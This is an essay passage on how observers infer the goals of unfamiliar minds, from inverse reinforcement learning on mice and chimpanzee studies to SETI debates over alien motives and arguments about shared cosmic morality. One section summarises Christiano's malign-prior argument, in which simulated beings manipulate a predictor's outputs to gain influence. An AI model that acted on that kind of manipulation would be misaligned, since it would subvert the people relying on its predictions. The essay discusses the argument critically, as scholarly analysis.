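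Researchers calculate the maps from the mice's behaviour, then choose names for them. Ashwood and colleagues call the second map of the mice without a water shortage "explore", though a strong wish to get away from home would fit much of it as well. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses the same experiment and labels the tendency to return to the entrance "tired" instead of "home". The paths do not show whether the mice wanted to rest or to be at home. The paper notes that its interpretation aligns well with the researchers' intuition, but this is reassuring only if their intuitions about mice are good.

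More recent methods predict the mice's behavior better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) allows an animal's goals to depend on what it has already done as well as on where it is. This suits the labyrinth, where a mouse that had just drunk could get no more water for 90 seconds. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate which goal is active from the path so far. It again identified water, home and exploration as the goals, and predicted unseen paths more accurately than the 2025 method.

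Sheng and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated agent, for which the right answer was known. Each time the agent ran into a barrier, its chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points, up to a limit of 90%. The method was not given the count of these frustrations, but its estimates followed the count closely, and the goal it inferred changed after repeated failures. This is good evidence that behaviour can reveal when an agent changes its goal, at least when the agent chooses in the way the method assumes.

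The number of goals is harder to establish. Sheng and colleagues' predictions of the mice's behavior kept improving as they allowed more goals, though only slightly after four. They settled on three, partly because they knew that the labyrinth offered water and a way home. When they applied the method to robot arms that people controlled remotely, it found four phases, which they named approach, grasp, carry and idle. An observer who knew only these phases would know how the operators moved objects but not why.

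*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) supports its reward maps partly by comparing them with a "perfect" map on which the researchers placed the rewards by hand. This is a sensible check for a thirsty mouse, because people know roughly what its map should look like, but nobody could draw such a map for a creature whose needs were unknown.

### Apes that may read only behaviour

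Research on chimpanzees raises the question of whether predicting others well requires knowing anything about their minds. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee leaves a banana alone whenever a dominant one is facing it. She may understand that he can see the banana and wants it, or she may have learned only that dominant animals tend to take food they are facing.

*Snipping or Editing?* sets out the mind-reading and behaviour-reading hypotheses as causal chains. On the mind-reading hypothesis, another individual's behaviour leads an observer to form beliefs about that behaviour, then beliefs about the other's mind, and then to act. The behaviour-reading hypothesis leaves out the beliefs about the other's mind. Since a mind-reader also has to start from what it can observe, any visible cue from which it could infer what the other sees could instead guide its behaviour directly.

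Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that crediting chimpanzees with a theory of mind adds no explanatory power, and that more experiments of the usual kind won't help. In *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind*, Povinelli and Vonk (2006) call for experiments that could show when an animal must be reasoning about mental states. Defenders of mind-reading can reply that an explanation without mental states may have fewer steps but isn't necessarily simpler, since a chimpanzee's single belief that another individual sees the food may replace a long list of separate rules about eyes, heads and barriers.

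An experiment could avoid part of the problem by using two hoods that look equally opaque from outside, but the wearer can see through one of them. A chimpanzee would try on both, then meet a dominant animal wearing one of them. If she took food only when the other animal wore the hood that had blinded her, a rule about visible behaviour could hardly explain her choice, because she would never have seen how others behave in those hoods.

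To pass, however, she would have to assume that the hood affects him as it affected her. That is a reasonable assumption about another chimpanzee, but her own experience would mislead her about an animal that found its way by sound.

### Nagel's bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that some facts about a mind are accessible only from a point of view like its own. His example was the bat, which finds its way by sound. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth learns only what it would be like for *her* to live as a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought that even a complete physical account of its brain would not answer that.

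This limit does not seem to apply to most goals. A biologist can learn that a bat wants moths by watching it turn when a moth turns, ignore a falling leaf and stop hunting once it has eaten enough. Nagel accepted that we can attribute general forms of pain, fear, hunger and lust to bats from their structure and behaviour. A colour-blind person can learn that a friend prefers red walls to green ones, and how much she would pay for them, without knowing what red looks like to her.

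The limit matters more if creatures ultimately want experiences. Suppose a bat hunts one kind of moth because the moth's echo is pleasant, as someone might choose a wine for its taste. An observer could discover which moths the bat prefers and predict how it would respond to another species with the same echo. The observer could describe the bat's goal as the experience this echo produces, but would not know what that experience is like. This is enough to predict the bat's behavior and even to help the bat, but perhaps not to understand why anyone would care about the experience.

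### Values that nobody has seen in action

Even a lifelong record of behaviour leaves out how a creature would react to things it never encounters. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that he has never had a chance to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He is still confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because the cousin presumably values his health and a scorpion threatens it.

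De Font-Reaulx argues that many values follow from others in this way. He defines the value of an outcome $o$ as its intrinsic value, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes vaccination reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected harm falls from 10 to 4, a gain of 6. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, getting vaccinated is worth 5 overall. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth −1. Conversely, an observer who sees her get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu.

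He criticises inverse reinforcement learning for losing this structure. An observer who uses it might conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding, and would then have no reason to expect her to avoid people with flu. His proposal lets an observer represent the difference between final and instrumental goals, but the observer still needs evidence of which are which, since Miriam may have gone to the clinic because her employer pays for it.

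An observer who had learned an unfamiliar creature's basic values and its beliefs about the world could use the formula to predict its attitude to disasters that have never happened. But we are confident about Macron's cousin because we know he is human. A creature with a thick shell might not mind a scorpion, and one that eats scorpions might welcome one.

### What mammals have in common

Minds resemble each other to different degrees. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that much of what people value goes back to early mammals. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian values, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend mostly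 on evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain, which differ less between species than the outer layers do.

Sarma and Hay want to give machines that learn human values a better starting point, so that the machines need fewer examples. The same starting point would help someone studying an unknown mammal. An observer who expects grief can recognise it the first time a young animal cries when its mother leaves. Without that expectation, the observer would have to consider many other explanations.

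Starting from our own feelings makes it harder to understand an animal that is not a mammal. A sea turtle buries her eggs on a beach and never returns to them. An observer looking for care and grief might think she is neglecting her young, when she may have no wish to look after them.

Sarma and Hay suggest a way to examine their hypothesis. Once the technology exists, researchers could infer goals from large collections of videos of people, of other mammals and of other animals, and compare the results. If the goals of people and other mammals were alike, that would support the hypothesis, but only if the method had not been trained on human descriptions of animals. Otherwise it might find human goals in other mammals because people had attributed those goals to them.

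### A test with known answers

A decisive test needs an agent that is unlike the observer and whose goals somebody already knows. No animal meets the second condition. Researchers could instead program several hundred simulated creatures, each with a goal in its code and a planner that looks for ways to achieve it, and put them in worlds with unfamiliar physics. They should write the goals directly rather than train the creatures with rewards, because a trained creature might pursue a proxy for the reward, and then the researchers wouldn't know its actual goal.

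Half of the creatures would have goals that people share, such as finding food or staying near companions. The rest would want things that no person wants for their own sake, such as an even number of blue stones on the left side of every valley. The two sets of goals should be equally complicated and equally visible in behaviour. Some creatures should also make mistakes that people don't make. Others should have no goals, to show how often observers see goals that aren't there.

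A second team would know the physics and watch each creature in several different worlds, but would not be given a list of possible goals. They would then name the creature's goal and predict what it would do in a world they hadn't seen. A computer program with no information about human values would attempt the same task. If people identified 80% of the familiar goals and 75% of the strange ones, they would be inferring goals mostly from behaviour. If they identified 80% and 20%, while the program did equally well on both, they would be relying on the creatures' resemblance to themselves, and their success at reading mice and one another would be a poor guide to how well they would read aliens.

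The test could not settle every dispute about values. However long the second team watched, they could not rule out the reversed explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. For example, a creature that always takes the best route to water might want to avoid water and pick the worst plan for doing so.

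## What SETI researchers infer about alien motives

Researchers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have no aliens to watch, so they cannot use observation to test their guesses about what aliens want. They know the laws of physics and something about conditions on other planets, and they know that decades of searching have found no one. Many still draw conclusions about what other civilisations want, because it is hard to infer anything from the silence without assuming something about motives.

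In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, so if civilisations were common, some should have had time to reach Earth. The *Fermi paradox* is the conflict between this expectation and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations.

In 1975 Michael Hart argued that nobody has colonised the galaxy, because there are no aliens on Earth. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he saw nothing in physics that prohibits travel between stars. The astronomer Jason Wright has calculated that probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft, spreading from star to star, could reach every star in the galaxy within two billion years, which is less than half of Earth's age of 4.5 billion years.

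These figures show that probes could be here, but they would be here only if somebody had wanted to send them. David Brin's *principle of non-exclusiveness* is meant to give a reason to think somebody did. It holds that alien species will not all behave alike, and only one of them has to send out probes for some to be here.

How strong this principle is depends on the numbers. Suppose $N$ civilisations have existed in the galaxy and each had an independent probability $p$ of sending probes that would have reached us. The probability that none did is

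$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

If each of 1,000 civilisations had a 1% chance of expanding, the probability of a silent galaxy would be about 1 in 23,000. That probability would be about 90% with 10 civilisations at a 1% chance each, or with 100,000 at a one-in-a-million chance each. An observer who sees silence can infer that $Np$, the number of civilisations multiplied by each one's chance of expanding, is probably small, but not whether civilisations are rare or rarely want to expand.

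The formula also assumes that civilisations decide independently, but a physical obstacle would stop all of them. Drake (1985) considers the suggestion that space contains undiscovered particles about a centimetre across, which would destroy a ship moving at a few percent of the speed of light. He notes that studies of meteors do not support the suggestion. Without such an obstacle, anyone who thinks civilisations are common has to explain why none of them wanted to come.

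### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened Hart's argument with *von Neumann probes*, machines that travel to another star and build copies of themselves from local materials. If every probe built two more, there would be over 100 billion of them after 37 rounds. Tipler estimated that they could fill the galaxy in 300 million years. The civilisation would have to pay for only the first few probes, and would need to want to explore only until it launched them.

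Much of the dispute in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters published in Physics Today in March 1982, concerned motives. The astronomer Frank Drake objected to Tipler's "readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". To bring results within about a century, a mission would have to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and Drake calculated that launching it would take as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. He thought a civilisation would rather build cities on its oceans and turn its polar regions into gardens.

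Tipler replied that thermonuclear explosions could propel the probe. He expected that within 400 years its cost would fall to about $100 billion, half the American defence budget of 1982. A much slower probe would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion.

Another reader, Michael Gerver, accepted the $30 billion but doubted that anyone would spend it on a project with no results for 10,000 years. He could easily believe that the probability of any given species doing so was below one in ten billion. If so, probably none of even a billion civilisations in the galaxy would attempt it. Nobody has a way to check Gerver's figure, whereas Tipler and Drake could settle their disagreement about energy by calculation.

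The physicist Gregory Benford argued that the machines would mutate as they copied themselves and might compete with their makers for raw materials. A society wise enough to plan a thousand years ahead would foresee this and keep its probes within about a thousand light-years of home. This prediction is reasonable for cautious societies, but a single careless society is enough for Brin's principle to apply.

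Replying to Tipler in 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman called his approach solipsistic because it makes humanity the only technological civilisation, which conflicts with the Copernican principle that we have no special place in the universe. Sagan explained the silence largely in terms of character. According to Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), he thought that humanity had to grow up or destroy itself in a nuclear war, and that other species that failed to cure themselves of aggression would also destroy themselves.

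Newman and Sagan also proposed in 1981 that colonies spread through a galaxy much as a gas diffuses. In the simplest models of a population that grows and diffuses, the frontier's speed is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so a civilisation that grows a hundred times more slowly spreads ten times more slowly. How fast a civilisation chooses to grow again depends partly on what it wants.

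The Copernican principle doesn't settle the dispute. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky warned in 1972 that scientists might have overreacted to the old belief that the universe was made for man. A reader of Centauri Dreams adds that if intelligent life is abundant but nobody else explores, humans are still special because of their drive to explore. Sagan and Newman's view therefore still makes humans unusual, though for their motives rather than their existence.

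### What physics limits

Some physical limits apply to every civilisation, whatever it wants. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity*, point out that exchanging messages with a planet 50 light-years away takes a century. Delays this long make it hard to coordinate a war between stars, and equally hard to run a peaceful federation.

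Physics also limits growth. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts. If its power use grew by 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output after about 3,100 years and that of 100 billion suns after about 5,600. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no civilisation could reach enough stars in time to sustain that growth.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum offer the difficulty of sustaining exponential growth as a reason we have not detected alien civilisations. Under their *sustainability solution*, civilisations that expand rapidly collapse, and those that last have learned to grow slowly or not at all. Physics supports only part of this. Exponential growth has to stop, but a frontier could still advance at a steady speed for billions of years, with the volume behind it growing as the cube of time. Whether civilisations collapse, stabilise or continue at that slower pace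 depends on their institutions and wishes.

Energy use also leaves a trace. A civilisation that uses a star's whole output must give off an equal amount of waste heat, which astronomers could look for in the infrared. They could estimate from the glow how much power the civilisation uses and at what temperature its machines run. They could not tell what the machines were for, since computers simulating lives would glow the same whether those lives were happy or miserable.

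### Who holds most of the settled space

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, divide civilisations into *loud* ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and *quiet* ones, which fail to do at least one of these. This division supports the argument that civilisations that expand will hold most settled space, whatever most civilisations want.

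If a fraction $p$ of civilisations expand and each of these holds $V$ times as much space as one that doesn't, the expanders' share is

$$\frac{pV}{pV + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose 1% of civilisations expand, and each of these holds a million times the volume of a quiet one. Out of every hundred civilisations, the expander holds 1,000,000 units of space and the other 99 hold one unit each, so expanders hold about 99.99% of the occupied space. If only one civilisation in a million expands, expanders still hold about half.

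A factor of a million may be far too low. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each loud civilisation will eventually control at least 100,000 galaxies, and that an average galaxy has about 100 million stars. That is ten trillion stars, compared with one for a civilisation that stays at home. Even if only one civilisation in a trillion expanded, the expanders would hold about 91% of all settled stars.

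Hanson and colleagues infer that expanders exist from how early humanity appeared, since the formula doesn't show this. They assume that life has to pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level, which makes the chance of success within a time $T$ proportional to $T^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps. With their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear long after today, and we look surprisingly early. They explain this by proposing that expanders will fill the universe and leave no room for later civilisations.

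Planets around long-lived stars might be uninhabitable, which would also explain why humanity appeared when it did. Hanson and colleagues reply that such theories assume advanced life must follow a path close to Earth's. They have a point, but their own explanation assumes that some civilisations will want to take nearly everything within reach and be able to do so.

A theory of expanding aliens also has to explain why we see none of them, and here physics does help. Suppose a civilisation begins expanding a billion light-years away. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its first light reaches us after a billion years. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, we can watch it approach for another billion years. At 99% of the speed of light, we have only about ten million years between first seeing it and its arrival. Because we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that such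 civilisations expand at over half the speed of light, and estimate that they already control 40 to 50% of the universe.

The same model implies that neighbours are unlikely. There would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one before we should expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's whole history. If 1% of civilisations become loud, there are about 100 quiet ones for every loud one, and the expected number of other civilisations in our galaxy's history is below 0.01.

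### What else expanders would want

Knowing that a civilisation expands rules out some values, such as a belief that settling other stars is a desecration, if held strongly enough to prevent it. If only 1% of civilisations expand, learning that a particular one does provides about 6.6 bits of information, though some of that may concern its abilities rather than its wishes. But Bostrom's argument that resources serve almost any final goal implies that most capable civilisations would expand. If 99% did, learning that one does would provide only about 0.01 bits.

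A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives could first spread as fast as possible and begin creating those lives after reaching its last star. Its probes would have to carry extra instructions. If these slowed the probes by one part in a billion, then over a journey of a billion light-years they would fall one light-year behind those of a civilisation that wants only territory. Selection would therefore hardly favour civilisations that value territory over those that value happiness.

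Selection could be much stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations. If two civilisations start far apart and neither meets anyone, one that expands 1% slower ends up with about 3% less volume. But if two groups set out from the same star in the same direction, a group that is 1% slower falls 100 light-years behind over 10,000 light-years, and the faster group reaches every new star first. Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that colonists at the leading edge would therefore come to value mainly whatever keeps them there.

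This requires values to vary and change along the way. Benford's point about mutating machines suggests they would. But machines can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so a civilisation might make its values permanent before it leaves home. In that case, the values on the frontier would be those of whoever controlled the launch.

Selection most clearly favours patience, since every group that keeps up with the others' expansion has to postpone whatever else it wants. How selection affects concern for suffering is harder to predict. A civilisation that feared spreading misery might stop to consider whether to expand at all, and lose space to others that did not stop. It might also expand faster, to keep space from civilisations that would fill it with misery.

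Baum and colleagues show that many intentions remain possible. They distinguish *selfish* civilisations, which give intrinsic value only to their own lives or happiness, from *universalist* ones, which value the same things equally wherever they occur. A selfish civilisation might eat, enslave or attack us, or find us uninteresting. Even a universalist civilisation could destroy humanity, either to use Earth's resources for a greater total of whatever it values or because it saw us as a threat to others. Either kind could expand. They also warn that a civilisation may contain factions with different aims, as ours does, and they decline to assign probabilities to any of these scenarios.

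### Civilisations that stay out of sight

Other explanations of the silence suppose that civilisations are nearby but hidden. According to the *zoo hypothesis*, aliens treat Earth as a wildlife reserve and avoid disturbing it, perhaps until we reach some milestone, such as living sustainably. This works only if everyone who could reach Earth follows the rule. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that even if a civilisation agrees not to expand, splinter groups can launch their own missions once travel takes few enough resources. Splinter groups could also break the zoo's rule, and the delay of light makes it hard to police them. A single dominant civilisation with guards near Earth could enforce the rule, however, and Hanson and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption without arguing against it.

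According to the *dark forest* hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, civilisations hide because they expect any stranger who finds them to attack. This assumes that all civilisations share the same fear, or that those without it have already died. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for more than two billion years, so anyone who destroyed living planets as a precaution has had plenty of time to notice this one. Attackers interested only in technology would have had less time, since Earth's radio signals have travelled only about a hundred light-years.

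Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed the *aestivation hypothesis* in 2018. Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a piece of information is proportional to the computer's temperature, so once the universe has cooled to a tenth of its present temperature, the same energy will erase ten times as much information. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible might therefore stay dormant for billions of years.

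The physics is sound, but it gives a reason to wait only to someone who hardly discounts the future. At the 2.4% annual discount rate that Rogers derived for humans, a tenfold gain would justify waiting at most 96 years. Sleepers would also have a reason to stop stars from burning up fuel in the meantime, but the stars we can see are burning freely.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could spread through space while leaving only faint traces. The absence of galaxies whose entire energy output is being harvested suggests that loud civilisations on that scale are rare or absent, but it is much weaker evidence against quiet machines. If the paper is right, the formula for settled space still applies, but Hanson and colleagues can no longer infer the expanders' speed from an empty-looking sky. They acknowledge this possibility, and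 predict that astronomers might then find long circular borders between settled and unsettled space.

### Projecting human motives

John Daugman complained in Physics Today that Tipler's aliens were so human that they ought to drive Chevys and eat Wonder Bread. Two other readers, Eric Jones and Barham Smith, gave the charge some support by arguing that no "self-respecting product of Darwinian evolution" would give the galaxy to machines, and by citing human history as clear evidence that migrants would follow the probes. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* describes a related habit in SETI of treating humanity's ability to conceive of a project as a sign that an older species may already have carried it out.

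Tipler's opponents also base their views of aliens on human concerns. Drake's polar gardens are an attractive human idea of the good life, and Sagan's account of species that must outgrow aggression came from his fears about nuclear war. Baum and colleagues observe that many discussions of contact follow from the author's own hopes and fears.

The selection argument is less open to this charge because it doesn't depend on why a civilisation expands, whether from piety, boredom or a programming error. It does require civilisations to have goals stable enough to last a long journey and machines that can make it, and both may be more particular to humans than they seem. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver, like Gould, doubts that evolution tends to produce human-like intelligence. Dolphins and octopuses, for example, have never built radio telescopes, perhaps because they had no need of them.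 If he is right, expanding civilisations are rare, but those that exist still hold most of the settled space.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Most of these premises about motives have at least some observable consequences.

| Explanation of the silence | Premise about motives | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | Some would spread or signal if they existed | Many suitable planets without life | Signs of technology around several nearby stars |
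| Lasting civilisations grow slowly | Nobody breaks away to expand | Old industry confined to single stars | A large region of settled galaxies |
| Loud civilisations are far away | Some want to expand and transform what they settle | Circular borders in the sky | Many long-lived quiet civilisations in our galaxy |
| Zoo | Everyone able to reach Earth leaves it alone | A working probe hidden among the asteroids | An open visit or broadcast |
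| Dark forest | Fear of strangers outweighs other wishes | Remains of civilisations destroyed soon after they became visible | Old civilisations that broadcast openly |
| Aestivation | Near-total patience about computing | Matter and energy that something is holding in reserve | Fuel going to waste everywhere |
| Quiet machines | Expanding matters more than using all available energy | Artefacts on the Moon or among the asteroids | Thorough searches that find none |

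Some searches for alien probes and artifacts are cheap. In the early 1980s, Robert Freitas looked for probes at the points where the gravity of Earth and the Moon would help hold them in place, and found none. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have suggested searching photographs of the lunar surface, and AI models have already found debris from human missions in such images. No search could refute the strongest version of the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens surround Earth with a false sky.

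Hanson and colleagues' model predicts even one other civilisation active in the galaxy now only if more than ten million stay quiet for each one that becomes loud, assuming quiet ones last a million years. A single radio signal from elsewhere in the galaxy would therefore suggest that either the model is wrong or hardly any civilisation ever expands. It would not show whether the quiet ones had no wish to expand, tried and failed, or died first.

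## What laws alone say about all possible civilisations

An observer who knows only the laws of physics might be able to say how common different wants are, but has no planet to look at and so can't say what any particular creature wants. In the same way, someone who knows how dice behave knows that a pair is six times as likely to total seven as twelve, but can't predict the next throw.

Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, calls the study of this question *metacosmology*. Researchers would work out which simple laws produce intelligent life, what goals that life has, and how common each goal is. When another researcher said he could hardly imagine being more than 95% confident in an argument of this kind, Kosoy replied that this was because people don't yet know any metacosmology.

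### From laws to a distribution of goals

To find the share of civilisations that hold a value $v$, the observer would average over every possible set of laws $L$:

$$P(v) = \frac{\sum_L w(L)\,n(L)\,p(v \mid L)}{\sum_L w(L)\,n(L)}.$$

Here $w(L)$ is the weight the observer initially gives the laws $L$, $n(L)$ is the number of civilisations those laws produce, and $p(v \mid L)$ is the share of those civilisations that hold the value $v$.

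Physics doesn't determine whether an observer should count every civilisation or count each inhabited universe once, and the choice can change which laws dominate. Suppose laws A take 100 bits to describe and laws B take 110, and each extra bit halves the weight. A then gets 1,024 times the weight of B. If A produces one civilisation and B produces a million, counting every civilisation favours B by nearly 1,000 to one, while counting each inhabited universe once favours A by 1,024 to one.

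The weights also depend on the programming language. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells live or die according to how many neighbours are alive. Its rules take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes to write, depending on the language. The longest version is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, longer than the shortest. If the description of another universe stayed the same length, switching languages could change the relative odds of the two universes by a factor of $2^{720}$, a number with 217 digits.

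The cosmologist George Ellis, quoted in *On Explaining Everything* (Taschetto, 2019), points out that nobody can define a space of possible universes without assuming some laws, or laws about laws, that all of them share.

The observer then has to know which laws produce life. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe whose inhabitants pursue goals. It assumes that a starting pattern for intelligent life in the Game of Life could fit in an 8-by-8 square of cells. The evidence for this is weak. Ten cells can start a pattern that grows forever, and in a variant of the game, twelve cells can copy themselves, but a pattern can do either without pursuing goals.

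Finally, the observer needs to know what share of inhabitants hold each value. Models of natural selection would help, but to use them the observer would also have to derive facts such as generation lengths and mating habits from the laws.

An argument by Paul Christiano shows how far such an inference can get. He imagines someone who makes predictions by considering every program that could have produced their observations, and trusts the shortest ones most. Some short programs simulate universes in which life evolves. The inhabitants might realise that somebody is relying on their universe's output, and alter that output to gain influence. They would only have to want influence, which is useful for almost any final goal.

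*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists the other conditions the argument requires. The laws must be simple, and life must evolve under them fairly early, because specifying a very late moment takes extra description. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care what happens in other universes. This last condition concerns their final goals, and the argument gives little reason to expect it to hold. The post concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed but probably fails in practice.

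*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a universe's weight falls so quickly with the length of its program that a single simple universe might outweigh all the others, in which case the influences of civilisations with different goals would not cancel out. The distribution of values would then mostly reflect what one kind of creature wants, and changing the programming language could change which kind.

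### Cooperation without contact

Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that the values of creatures nobody will ever meet could matter in practice. He starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. Taking the money always pays a player $5 more, but each player gets only $5 if everyone takes it and $38 if everyone gives. Hofstadter argued that players who know they think alike should give, because each player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Many decision theorists disagree, because one player's choice has no effect on what the others do.

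Oesterheld applies the argument to a universe, or collection of universes, so large that many of its inhabitants reason about such problems the way we do. Suppose someone who cares only about suffering lives where little suffering is left. She could do 1 unit of good by her own standards or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art and discovery. Her choice to help them would be evidence that agents like her elsewhere will help to reduce suffering in places she can't reach.

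She can help only if she has some idea of what the distant agents value. Oesterheld describes two ways values might be distributed. They might form small, isolated clusters, so that a slightly wrong guess benefits nobody, or they might fill a compact region, so that such a guess benefits somebody else. On Earth, many people share the moral views of the Bible and many share those of the Quran, but few hold a mixture of the two. Oesterheld thinks such mixtures are rare partly because of historical accident, and that a large enough universe would contain all of them.

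He only needs to estimate what agents want for places they will never visit, since nobody here can affect how those agents' friends treat them. He suggests two methods, one starting from human values and the other from the processes that shape values anywhere, such as biological and cultural evolution.

Most of the specific values in Oesterheld's estimate come from human data. In one study, Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana or a rise in the number of atheists. People supported a change mainly if they expected it to make others more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered less. Oesterheld takes this as a tentative sign that distant agents may care about one another's character as well as their welfare.

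Oesterheld also looks at people who already reason in the way his argument requires, though he calls the results "very weak evidence". In a survey of philosophers, answers to a puzzle that tests for this reasoning correlated only weakly with other philosophical views (at most about 0.15, which explains about 2% of the variation). Members of the online forum LessWrong overwhelmingly accept the reasoning, and they are also mostly liberal and unusually concerned about animals, but both traits may be accidents of how the community formed.

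For the second method, he mostly refers readers to existing work on evolution and suggests corrections. For example, civilisations that destroy themselves or never leave their home planet should count for less, and many lasting civilisations may have handed control to AI systems whose values differ from their makers'.

He is most confident that extraterrestrials will care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, and that many will probably care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents. He also warns that species can have values of the same form without having a reason to help each other. If every species reveres its own authorities, our reverence for ours does not benefit the other species. An observer who correctly predicted that loyalty is common everywhere would still not know whom or what each species is loyal to.

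### The verdict on stealing

Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, looks for moral verdicts that very different civilisations could agree on without meeting. He begins with a puzzle of the kind the economist Thomas Schelling made famous. Two people agree to meet in Paris tomorrow, but the phone network fails before they settle on a place or time. Critch expects most people to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose it.

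He then imagines asking each member of a population separately whether something is good or bad. Everyone is trying to give the most common answer, and everyone knows this. If most would answer "good", the thing is *Schelling-good* for that population. In the cosmic version, the population is every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation.

Such civilisations share no landmarks, so Critch looks for common ground in what it takes to survive. He argues that the norms most likely to stand out are those that help at every scale: within groups, between groups, and between groups of groups. Each norm holds only other things being equal, so "lying is bad" still allows for lies worth telling.

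Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking an agent's resources without permission in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument has five steps:

1. It is easy to see why a civilisation would condemn stealing, because anything with plans and parts needs some of its resources to stay where they are.
2. It is hard to describe a civilisation that openly endorses stealing, since its members would have to spend so much on guarding things from one another.
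3. Other civilisations can notice this difference as easily as we can.
4. Because everyone is trying to match everyone else, noticing the difference draws them all towards the answer with the simpler argument.
5. The cosmic answer is therefore that stealing is bad.

Critch accepts that simple arguments can mislead. Suppose 10% of civilisations would call something good for a simple reason, 20% would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason too difficult for us to follow. We might well guess that most would call it bad, when in fact 80% would call it good.

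One reader of the essay objected that a civilisation that robs outsiders would find the question unnatural. It would instead ask separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from others, and would expect everyone to agree that the first is bad and the second is good. Critch replied that theft between groups is just theft at the next scale up, and that larger alliances also do better without it. This reply is convincing for groups that could form an alliance, but less so for a civilisation that meets only much weaker ones or never meets any.

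Wei Dai objected that the question may be specific to humans. When he writes software with AI agents, he shuts down those that go wrong and takes back their resources without asking. A civilisation whose agents all serve one central mind might think that asking permission wastes time, or might never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch answered that his thought experiment stipulates that everyone faces the same question. That defends the definition against Dai's objection, but it means that an observer can't infer from the thought experiment that real civilisations care about the answer.

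Another reader proposed that the cosmic answer would permit exploiting powerless beings. Critch disagreed, because any civilisation might become powerless and would then want protection. He was less confident about this than about stealing.

### Agreement without shared values

Even if Critch is right about stealing, he has shown what civilisations would answer in a guessing game, not what they want. He distinguishes between recognising a norm, endorsing it and following it. Suppose 1% of civilisations weakly follow a norm, 99% have no view, and none follows the opposite norm. The norm could still be the cosmic answer if its advantages are easy to see.

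Critch says that in some communities where he grew up, anyone trying to match other people's answers would have said that premarital sex was bad, although most people were having it. An observer who knew that answer would have known what people expected one another to say, but would have been wrong about what most of them did.

A civilisation that condemns stealing may do so only because theft disrupts its plans. The norm would then be a means to other ends, which the observer would still have to discover. Oliver Habryka asked why he should follow cosmic norms rather than his own all-things-considered morality. Critch recommends them only as one consideration among many, partly because following simple, recognisable norms makes an agent easier to cooperate with.

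### The cosmic host

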